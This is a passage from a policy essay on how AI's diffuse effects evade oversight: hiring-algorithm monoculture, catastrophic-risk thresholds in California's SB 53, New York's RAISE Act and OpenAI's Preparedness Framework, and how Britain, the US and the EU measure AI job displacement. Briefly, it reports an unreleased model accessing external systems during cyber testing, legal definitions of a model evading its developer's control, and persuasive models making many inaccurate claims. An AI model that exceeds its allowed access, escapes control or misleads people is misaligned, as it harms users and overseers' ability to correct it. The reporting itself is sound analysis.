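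For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there closely matched the independent baseline. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and ten employers deciding independently would all tend to reject someone who suited none of them. The pymetrics data don't show who was qualified, so the 4 per cent figure measures shared rejection, which may or may not reflect shared error.

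A simulation partly addresses this objection. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 of its past applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable by every model's standard. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulated applicants tried only positions linked to their own by other people's applications, they needed 25 attempts to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the rejections were independent.

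The same data show that pooled figures from real use can also hide a problem. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. The first rate is about 90 per cent of the second, above the four-fifths level below which American regulators may suspect discrimination. But in about 11 per cent of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants fell below four-fifths by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

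Theoretical results differ on whether monoculture makes people worse off overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that companies relying on the same algorithm can end up with weaker hires than if each used its own, less accurate method. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a later model in which companies may lose but the average applicant gains. Even then, a small group of applicants could lose badly. Examining a single system could not reveal any of these effects.

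Test results can also go out of date as other people adopt similar technology. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that books reservations. It passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens compete for the same scarce slots, and the evaluation no longer describes the conditions in which the agent works.

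### Thresholds for sudden events

Legal thresholds make the gap wider. California's SB 53 (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and the larger ones to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must be one "arising from a single incident", and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

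- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses almost the same words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026 (MLex, 2026, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act also specifies that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

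Job displacement falls outside both definitions, no matter how many jobs are lost. If employers used a model to cut a million jobs over three years, the lost wages would far exceed $1 billion, but there would be no single incident and none of the listed conduct, and future wages are not obviously property. Epistemic dependence and power concentration fall outside the definitions for the same reasons. Both laws also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a federal government that lawfully used AI to gather power would be exempt.

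The gradual loss of human oversight comes closest to being covered, because both laws mention oversight and control. But there the terms refer to a model that commits a crime unsupervised or escapes. In the benefits office, oversight is lost because reviewers sign files without reading them, even though the model has not evaded anyone.

The legislators had reason to define the risk narrowly, since they were writing about disasters and a narrow definition tells companies what they have to do. The two states differ in how easily they could widen it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on updating the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but this duty does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law. From 2028, the office's annual report must also include any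 information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

OpenAI sets its own thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that governs when it will release a powerful model. The version of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

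1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the level above.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. "Instantaneous or irremediable": people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

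Because the last criterion uses the word "or", it leaves more room for slow harms than the state laws do. Power concentration might qualify as irremediable because people who have gained power can block attempts to take it back, but it would probably fail the measurability criterion because no test of a model closely tracks it. Job displacement could easily be severe enough in dollars, but it would be hard to fit under the last criterion because it builds up over years and governments can respond with benefits or retraining. Epistemic dependence is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

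OpenAI's framework tracks AI self-improvement, partly because faster AI research could outpace the company's ability to keep control. This addresses human oversight in OpenAI's own laboratory better than in a benefits office that uses AI.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the first version of the framework but removed it in April 2025. The company wrote that many of the challenges required solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It now relies on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory matter.

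The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion needs a response from society but denied that this let OpenAI "off the hook". His argument is stronger, because a problem that needs a response from society still needs measuring, and OpenAI can study its unreleased models when the public cannot. The framework also has a second tier for capabilities that fall short of the five criteria but deserve more research, and OpenAI did not put persuasion there either.

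In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the European code of practice. The older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its own approach. The European code makes harmful manipulation a compulsory subject, so part of the persuasion question should come back there. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, as eWeek (2026) reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. It was tightening its controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during cyber testing, again a sudden event with a known cause.

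*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) compared 32 laws, standards and company policies and found that none set an enforceable numerical limit on total harm to the economy. It attributes this to their focus on whether a system behaves safely in its intended use. That focus can miss job losses, which come from many compliant systems affecting the same labour market.

Kandasamy argues for his own measure, a formula that combines people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability in one score. His simulation shows how hard it would be to write such a threshold. He trained software agents to maximise the score, and they scored well with a great deal of automation and little redistribution, which defeated the measure's purpose.

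### No culprit and no incident

Incident reporting reveals a harm only if someone notices an event and can connect it to a model. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York will give them 72 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. In both states, a report must include the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. A law graduate who can't find a traineeship because firms have stopped offering them couldn't give a date or name a particular model.

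The report by Reid and colleagues explains why it leaves out such harms. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote it for the Australian government, which funded the work. It covers risks that arise when AI agents deal with one another, and sorts them by whether one organisation governs all the agents, several do so under agreed rules, or nobody does. For each risk, it identifies who could act.

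Effects on society that come "not from any single attributable failure, but in aggregate" fall outside its scope. These include gradual disempowerment. Reid and colleagues think the market is unlikely to stop it, partly because companies assessing their own risks give little weight to harms such as the loss of dignity at work. They also note that some harms result from many reasonable actions, with "no decisive contributor" whom a victim could pursue. They leave the legal questions to lawyers and regulators.

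The exclusion makes sense in a guide for organisations that deploy agents, since no one organisation could control the combined effect of all the others. Reid and colleagues call for AI safety researchers and other disciplines to study the subject further, but they don't name a public body to do it.

### What tests can measure, and what they need beside them

Defenders of capability evaluations can reply that tests measure the precursors of structural effects well. For example, a model that translates badly is unlikely to replace many translators. Testing what share of a job's tasks a model can do may therefore give a warning long before employment figures change, and experiments can measure how persuasive a model is before millions of people talk to it. Testers can also repeat the same test on each new model, while official statistics arrive late and reflect many causes.

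This is a good reason to keep testing, but a precursor doesn't determine most of the outcome. Kandasamy cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models. The estimate doesn't show which of these workers will lose their jobs and which will get more done. An institute that concentrates on the most powerful models would also have had no reason to examine the ones pymetrics built.

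Testers could do more by examining several systems together. The pymetrics simulation in effect did this by putting the same people through hundreds of models and counting how often the results agreed. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined the related hypothesis that systems built on the same training data or the same underlying model produce more similar outcomes for individuals. A government institute could give the leading models the same job applications or benefit claims and publish how far their errors overlap. It would then know the risk of shared error, but not how many employers use each model or whether anyone reads the rejected applications.

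To study a system's effects on society, a public body would need data on which organisations use it, for which decisions, and how often their staff overrule it. Vendors and their customers hold most of this information. Bommasani and colleagues got theirs under an agreement that gave pymetrics no veto over the research, but their access ended in December 2025. They recommend that policymakers give independent researchers new ways to study hiring algorithms. Without a legal right to such data, a public body would depend on the goodwill of the companies it studied, as Britain's institute already does when it tests models.

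Usage data record what people do with AI but can easily miss what they have stopped doing. Surveys can fill this gap if they ask the same people and organisations the same questions every year. Employers could report how many job applications are still read by a person and how many trainees they have taken on. Workers could do a short task without AI each year, which would show more than asking them whether they feel dependent on it.

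Finally, researchers need comparison groups. If companies that adopt AI hire fewer graduates, the cause may be high interest rates or a weak industry. Comparing them with similar companies that adopt AI later helps separate its effect from these other causes, although early adopters may already have been unusual. This method becomes harder to use as adoption spreads, because fewer organisations remain unaffected and researchers cannot run a baseline survey after adoption.

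## Does anyone own the loss of jobs to AI?

Job displacement ought to be the easiest of the four effects for a government to take responsibility for. Statistical agencies have counted workers for decades, and most rich countries have a ministry that pays unemployment benefit and funds retraining. But official statistics don't show how many people would have had jobs without AI.

### What the figures show in late 2026

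The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than it would have if they had kept growing as they did between 2005 and 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) attributes this estimate to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds training.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Had the old trend continued, white-collar employment would have grown by 800,000 instead, so about 1.5 million jobs are missing. The researchers concluded that the gap resulted from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

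The estimate depends on the trend line being accurate, and the researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates also rose, and many companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. Job advertisements give a more specific clue. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was between 3 and 8 per cent below its average since 2021. Across the broader economy, the share had hardly changed.

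Official figures look less alarming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put unemployment at 4.1 per cent in October, with 165,000 more jobs than in September. Professional and business services, a sector with many office workers, had added 269,000 jobs in a year.

But if employment did fall, nobody could tell from the monthly figures how much of the fall AI had caused. The bureau sorts unemployed people by whether they lost a job, left one, are returning to the labour market or are entering it for the first time. If an AI model does the job a graduate would have started in, the bureau counts that graduate as a new entrant, just like one who started looking last week.

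Some analysts instead count the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The 2026 figure was 21 per cent of all the cuts the firm counted. In November, the firm noticed that insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, were citing AI.

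This count depends on what employers choose to say. A chief executive may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, because automation sounds better to investors, or may not mention AI, to avoid a public row. The count for 2026 is less than a tenth of the Burning Glass gap, although that gap built up over several years. If AI caused a third of the gap, it would account for about 3.5 times as many jobs as employers attributed to it in those eleven months.

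### Why it is hard to blame AI for a missing job

Suppose a law firm cuts its yearly intake of trainees from ten to six. In the same year, its income falls, high interest rates slow the property market, and an AI model begins to write the first drafts of its contracts. The partners may not know how many of the four places each change eliminated. Nobody has been dismissed, and the four graduates who would have got those places don't know that they would have been hired.

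A layoff produces a date, a list of names and often a legal notice, but a hire that never happens leaves no such record, so a rule that requires employers to report layoffs would not cover it. If most displacement happens through unmade hires, as the Burning Glass researchers suspect, even perfect layoff records would miss most of it.

Economists therefore compare occupations or companies that are more and less exposed to AI. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) identifies two main weaknesses in this method. Exposure indices usually measure whether AI could do a job's tasks, not whether any employer has used it to do them. Exposed industries, such as finance and information technology, also tend to be sensitive to interest rates, which began to rise before ChatGPT came out.

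According to the assessment, British job advertisements fell between 2022 and 2025 by 38 per cent in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21 per cent in less exposed ones. The number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44 per cent in 2024 alone. Yet hospitality, where exposure is fairly low, accounted for 53 per cent of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, so something besides AI was hurting employment.

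Studies of individual companies and graduates also suggest that beginners suffer first. Vickers reports in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* that, according to research at King's College London, British firms with workforces highly exposed to AI cut total employment by an average of 4.5 per cent after ChatGPT's release and junior positions by 5.8 per cent. In the United States, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates with the most exposed degrees initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. These new graduates would not be counted in layoffs, and those who found work would not be counted as unemployed either.

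Other studies find little or no effect on employment. The UK government's assessment cites Danish research that found no measurable difference in earnings, hours, or the creation and loss of jobs between workplaces that had adopted AI and those that had not. The Danish research deserves particular weight because it measured adoption instead of inferring it from job descriptions. But Denmark is one small country, and the research dates from 2025, before today's most capable AI agents were available.

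The evidence supports the conclusion that entry-level openings have shrunk in exposed occupations and that AI is probably one reason. It doesn't show that AI has reduced total employment in either country. To settle the matter, a public body would need records of which employers adopted AI and when, linked to records of whom they hired.

### Britain builds a body to measure the effect

In late 2025, Britain had no public assessment of how AI might affect employment. Diana Johnson, then employment minister, told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions had made "no current assessment" of it, though the government was planning for a range of outcomes. But an unnamed Whitehall source told Vickers that officials had commissioned several pieces of research, none of them for publication.

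That changed in January 2026, when the new AI and Future of Work Unit published the assessment described above. The unit also proposed tracking six groups of indicators in near real time: AI's capabilities, its adoption, changes within jobs, effects on different groups and regions, the wider economy, and new occupations. It intended to publish updates, but only if departments across government agreed on how to monitor the indicators and publish the results.

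The unit's research arm, which worked inside the AI Security Institute, had already run an experiment, described in the Institute's *AI and the future of work*. Researchers recruited 500 people online and randomly gave some of them access to a language model released in early 2025. The researchers took four activities common to many occupations from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of work and built a task around each. Software marked the answers, and people marked a sample to check the software.

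Access to AI raised the average score by 25 per cent and the points scored per minute by 61 per cent. The gains varied widely:

| Task | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | Quality up 22%; no significant change in speed |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | Quality up 23%; no significant change in speed |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | No significant effect |
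| Interpreting information for others | Time down 42%; no significant change in quality |

The institute calls these results preliminary because the sample was small. Even taken at face value, they cannot show what happens to jobs, because a team that scores 61 per cent more points a minute could do the same work in 38 per cent fewer hours, or 61 per cent more work in the same hours. The institute plans to test how well AI agents do the same tasks with minimal human help, which would measure more directly what employers could automate. The pilot shows that a security institute can contribute to labour research, but the institute did so as a partner of a unit with a separate remit.

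In June 2026 the government folded the unit into a larger body, the AI Economics Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes it as a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the science department, modelled on the AI Security Institute. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. One of its two functions is to build and analyse evidence on how AI affects productivity, employment and growth, including whether the gains reach all regions, income groups and generations. The other is to model how different paths for AI could affect the whole economy.

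The institute may be able to draw on an unusually wide range of data. It is discussing with the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics which records they could release for research. It inherits the unit's agreement with LinkedIn for data on skills and hiring. More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share information on how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed a joint statement promising "close collaboration", and the government committed to setting up a working group with them by the end of June.

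The tax records may be the most valuable. Employers report their payrolls to the tax authority whether or not they want to help researchers. If the institute could link those records to a reliable survey of AI adoption, it could check whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people than similar firms that adopt it later. The government has so far promised only to explore access to the records.

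The founding paper states that the institute "is not a policy-setting body". Departments remain responsible for decisions, and the institute supplies them with evidence. It will publish "selected analysis" where that supports open debate. One argument for this separation is that researchers who do not have to defend a policy may be more willing to find that it has failed. But because the institute will publish only selected analysis, unwelcome findings could stay inside government, and the paper does not require any department to respond to the institute's findings.

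The Chancellor announced another £23 million for the institute at the Budget. Andrew Western mentioned the money on 30 November in a reply for the Department for Work and Pensions to Catherine Fookes, a Labour MP (Fookes and Western, 2026). He did not say how many years it covers, so it is hard to compare with the AI Security Institute's £66 million a year.

Fookes asked what the department was doing to monitor AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. Western replied that the government was "actively monitoring" AI's impact, and pointed to the new institute, free training for adults, support for more than 400,000 young people and an AI Taskforce led by the minister for AI. He gave no figures for graduate or entry-level jobs and named no indicator the department was tracking. The reply goes further than "no current assessment", but it shows that the department is relying on another body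 to measure the effect.

Ministers are also preparing for a much worse outcome. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told an event at Labour's conference in September that a contingency plan for severe disruption to the jobs market was one of his top priorities (Koopman, 2026, *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses*). The plan could include changes to labour policy and regulation. Narayan stressed that there was no evidence that AI had caused an overall fall in British employment. Unemployment was 4.9 per cent in the three months to July, 0.2 points higher than a year earlier. But Narayan thought official figures might not capture some of the effect, because one technology company had told him it was recruiting fewer people after automating some tasks.

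A contingency plan is useful only if someone decides in advance when to use it, and Narayan did not say which indicator would trigger the plan or which department would carry it out. The choice matters because Britain currently gives workers little protection. Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, told Vickers that Britain has the third-lowest unemployment benefit in the OECD and that workers who leave a job to retrain lose all their income. If the government waited for unemployment to rise, it would act only after people had lost their jobs, and might miss those who never got one.

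### America's missing data

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the Department of Labor to lead a lasting federal effort to assess AI's effect on workers. In response, the department is to develop the AI Workforce Hub with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The hub is meant to produce regular analyses and plan for different levels of disruption. In April 2026 Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said it would open in "the coming months" and become the "central source of truth" on AI and work, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

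The Department of Labor does not appear to have launched the hub's data service yet. By July, its *AI Workforce Hub* website named 41 founding partners but still described the hub in the future tense. Officials have also described the hub in different ways. GovCIO Media's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* presents it as a source of AI literacy tools and hiring guidance. Such guidance may help jobseekers, but Congress cannot use it to count the jobs lost.

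The partners include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, along with recruiters, payroll firms and large employers such as Walmart. Anthropic, whose published usage data many economists rely on, is not on the list, nor is any trade union. Stockton told FedScoop that unions were a "really important stakeholder" and that the department would continue to engage with them.

"The government does not have the data," Keith Sonderling, the acting labour secretary, told Axios in *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*. He said that the large technology companies and the largest employers had it, so the department has signed memorandums of understanding with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon to learn how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. Sonderling promised to publish the findings. He is in charge of measuring job losses, but he is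 sceptical that they will be widespread and expects AI to assist workers more than it replaces them.

Sonderling's remark is too sweeping. The Census Bureau published its study of graduates in September, so the government can learn something about displacement from its own research. But its main source of employment statistics, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is struggling to collect data. It surveys about 60,000 households and 119,000 businesses and government agencies every month, and response rates have fallen sharply. A government shutdown prevented it from collecting the household survey in October 2025.

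Politics has damaged trust in the bureau as well. In the summer of 2025, Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of rigging the figures. Economists across the political spectrum warned that interference could undermine confidence in the data. Sonderling blames a large downward revision after the 2024 election for the loss of trust. The Senate has since confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime economist at the bureau, as commissioner.

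The Bureau of Labor Statistics routinely revises its monthly jobs figures. It publishes an early estimate, adds late replies over the next two months, and once a year corrects the total against nearly complete tax records. These revisions limit what the monthly figures can show about AI. The bureau revised its August 2026 figure up by 53,000 jobs. Employers attributed an average of about 13,000 job cuts a month to AI in 2026, so that single revision was about four times as large as the monthly effect a researcher would be looking for. The bureau also treats a monthly change in total jobs as statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000.

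### What layoff notices have yielded

Under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, larger employers must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Several states have tried to use these notices to count jobs lost to AI. In March 2025, New York added a box to its form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology.

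More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They gave reasons such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation. Employers across the country were publicly citing AI for tens of thousands of cuts, so the form itself is a likelier explanation than AI having caused no mass layoffs in the state. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clearer guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". New York never amended the underlying statute, so employers may think the question is optional. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether to tick the box when AI was one of several causes.

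California's Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies when AI or other automated technology "wholly or substantially" causes displacement, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Employers must then add information about AI to the notices they already give. From July 2027, when the law takes effect, the state's Employment Development Department must publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement. It must also study how AI affects hiring, which at least directs a public body to look beyond layoffs. Connecticut's law, in force since October 2026, requires employers to disclose in their notices whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change.

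These laws still miss small or scattered cuts. According to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, the federal notice rule applies when an employer with at least 100 staff lays off 50 or more people at one site, and New York's applies when an employer with at least 50 staff lays off at least 25 people or a third of a site's workforce. A company could cut 20 jobs at each of ten large offices, 200 in total, without filing a notice under either rule. California kept its size thresholds, notice period and penalties when it added the AI disclosure, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

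A bill in Congress would go further. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in the Senate in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on AI-related layoffs, positions left unfilled because of AI, and any hiring and retraining that AI prompted, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators unveil bill requiring AI layoff reporting*. A bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. The legislation would be the first federal attempt to count the law firm's four missing trainees, but the partners would still have to decide how many to blame on AI. A New York bill would require annual reports that also include unfilled positions.

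The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* focuses on improving the government's own knowledge. It would give the hub a legal basis and require it to produce recurring analyses. The Census Bureau would track how workers move between at least 15 occupations that AI affects. The Department of Labor would publish job forecasts with margins of uncertainty and could hire up to 20 technical experts. The department would also have to hold a workshop to challenge the Bureau of Labor Statistics' assumptions about AI, and invite the government's AI institute to take part.

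Those occupational flows could reveal a good deal that layoff notices can't. If translators who leave their occupation used to become editors and now become delivery drivers, for example, the data would show the change without anyone having to name its cause. The bill's funding provisions are weaker. It authorises $6 million for the experts and $2 million for consultation over several years, but no new money for the hub, which would have to draw on existing budgets. The hub's duties would also lapse after four years.

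Neither bill has become law. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the PREPARE Act on 29 July 2026. Ken Clark, who runs the workforce board for Indianapolis, supported the bill in his testimony, *AI Is Not the Story We've Been Told* (Clark, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends in early January 2027, they will expire and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The two bills are among six on AI and employment that members of Congress introduced in the year to March 2026. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from an AI governance research centre, finds that the six bills mainly aim to collect better data and support training. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether training schemes could grow quickly enough if displacement came faster than in past technological changes. It suggests that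 a fuller response would strengthen unemployment insurance and prepare policies that the government could expand as AI's effect on jobs grew.

Private money has begun to fill part of the gap. RAISE US, which co-wrote the report on missing jobs, started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training. It chose to work with states and large employers instead of the federal government, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). A non-profit of that size can test ideas, but it has no duty to help every displaced worker, and no legislature can hold it accountable if it fails.

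### Europe pays for adjustment without measuring AI's share

In the European Union, responsibility is divided between EU institutions and national governments. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, compiles employment figures and asks businesses about their use of AI. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies living and working conditions, records large restructurings that companies announce. Neither can change employment policy.

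National governments pay unemployment benefits and most of the cost of retraining. The EU's European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers can pay for help such as training, job-search support and advice on starting a business after a large restructuring, normally one in which at least 200 people lose their jobs. Its 2021 regulation lists digitisation and automation among the possible causes, so a government could apply after a company replaced a call centre with AI.

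This is an advantage over a system that only counts layoffs, because a finding can lead to funding. Like that system, however, it leaves out people who were never hired. If call centres dismiss 200 workers, those workers may qualify, but 200 graduates whom call centres would once have hired do not.

### Evidence from the companies that sell AI

Britain and the United States have both turned to AI companies for evidence about how AI affects jobs. The practical argument for this is strong because a developer's records show which tasks people use its model for, how often they hand over a whole task, and how this changes from month to month. No household survey could provide the same detail as quickly.

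Outsiders can use such records to study AI's effect on pay and jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management used data from conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, to rate 321 occupations by actual AI use. They then compared changes in wages and employment in high-use and low-use occupations after 2023. Real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the high-use group, but they found no detectable effect on employment. They concluded that employers were holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

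If that is right, a government that tracked only job losses would miss much of the harm. But the result is based on one company's users. A profession that prefers another developer's model would look less exposed than it is, and heavy use in an occupation does not show which employers have reorganised their work. The UK government acknowledges in its founding paper that any single platform gives only a partial picture, which is one reason for it to work with four companies.

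The companies' conflicting interests create a harder problem. A developer may want politicians to believe that its product will not cause unemployment, but also want employers and investors to believe that it can replace expensive staff. Anthropic has published scenarios for the American job market under three levels of AI disruption, which Jassem (2026) covers in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. Such a forecast may be a sincere warning, but it also makes the product sound powerful. Readers can't correct for a company's bias without knowing whether it leads the company to overstate or understate job losses.

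Voluntary agreements add to this weakness. The British joint statement does not name any dataset that a company must supply, and companies can offer to build on analysis they have already published. It also has no term like the one that stopped pymetrics from vetoing research based on its records. A company could therefore share data at first, then become less helpful if the findings made it look bad.

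Governments can use information from AI companies without having to take it on trust. Governments already hold records of pay and employment, which the developers lack, and can require employers to say in a statistical survey whether they use AI. The Danish research shows that economists can study adoption and employment without an AI company's permission. Developers' records would then help explain changes that economists had already found in public data, and the Office for National Statistics or the Census Bureau could check the companies' claims against what happened to workers.

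### Who meets the four conditions?

Each jurisdiction has public bodies that meet some of the conditions for owning job displacement. The table below covers only displacement by AI, since all three jurisdictions already measure overall employment.

| | Measures it | Reports on it | Can act on it | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The AI Economics Institute has a clear duty, but is still gaining access to data | The institute publishes selected analysis | The Treasury and the Department for Work and Pensions, not the institute | Several ministers answer questions; none has a duty to explain a rise in displacement |
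| United States, federal | The AI Workforce Hub is meant to, with data from voluntary partners | The Department of Labor has promised to publish | The department funds training; larger measures need Congress | No official answers for AI's effect |
| United States, states | New York, California and Connecticut seek it through layoff notices | California must publish quarterly from 2027 | States run training and unemployment insurance | Governors and legislatures in general, but no named body |
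| European Union | Eurostat and Eurofound measure adoption and restructuring, not jobs lost to AI | Both publish regularly | National governments, with some help from the EU fund | Split between national and EU institutions |

Britain comes closest to meeting the first condition. It has a permanent institute with a published mission, expert leadership and new money, whose work covers hires that never happen. But the institute owns only part of the problem, much as the Office for National Statistics measures inflation but isn't responsible for controlling it. The Department for Work and Pensions has the budgets and the contact with jobseekers, yet when Fookes asked what it was monitoring, the department pointed to the institute. Narayan is preparing the contingency plan, and the Treasury would have to pay for most of it.

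In the United States, the Federal Reserve is responsible for employment as a whole. By law, it must pursue maximum employment as well as stable prices, so it would have to respond if AI caused mass unemployment. It uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, sets interest rates, publishes its reasoning, and sends its chair to testify to Congress twice a year. Axios reported that Kevin Warsh, the current chair, launched a task force in the summer of 2026 to look for faster sources of data. Lower interest rates can encourage employers in general to hire, but they cannot make a law firm restore its trainee places, and they may make it cheaper for the firm to invest in automation.

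American states have gone furthest in placing duties on employers, although New York's first year suggests that a duty without clear definitions achieves little. California's quarterly reports will be a better test of such duties. The EU has a fund that can pay for adjustment, but no EU body is required to find out whether AI has made adjustment necessary.

No British minister currently has to explain a large fall in graduate vacancies. Parliament could change this without giving the institute power over policy. It could require the institute to publish a fixed set of indicators every quarter, including graduate vacancies and the share of employers that have stopped recruiting trainees. It could also require the work and pensions secretary to explain in writing any large deterioration in these indicators, as the governor of the Bank of England does when inflation misses its target. The secretary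 would not have to prove that AI was to blame.

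## Does anyone own people's dependence on AI for knowledge and judgement?

"Dependence on AI" can mean at least four things. An AI model may change a person's mind. Someone may come to rely on it for comfort or company. People who hand a task to AI may lose the skill to do it themselves. And a society may rely on a few models that can all be wrong at the same time.

Only lost skills and shared sources are epistemic dependence in the full sense, because both make it harder to check what AI says. A person who has lost a skill can't check work that requires it, and a society with few independent sources has little to check against. But someone whom a chatbot has talked into a view on housing policy can still look up the figures, and someone who misses an AI companion may still be able to check its claims.

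### Persuasion and emotional reliance

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities ran the largest experiments on persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such discussion. In one of the three experiments, the researchers followed up with participants a month later and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

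The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, so that is a claim about every 25 seconds, too fast for anyone to check them. But the experiments didn't test whether participants became less able or less willing to check things afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot outside a paid study.

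The effects appear milder when people look for political information themselves. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 32 per cent of British chatbot users used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters. In an accompanying experiment, chatbots and internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount.

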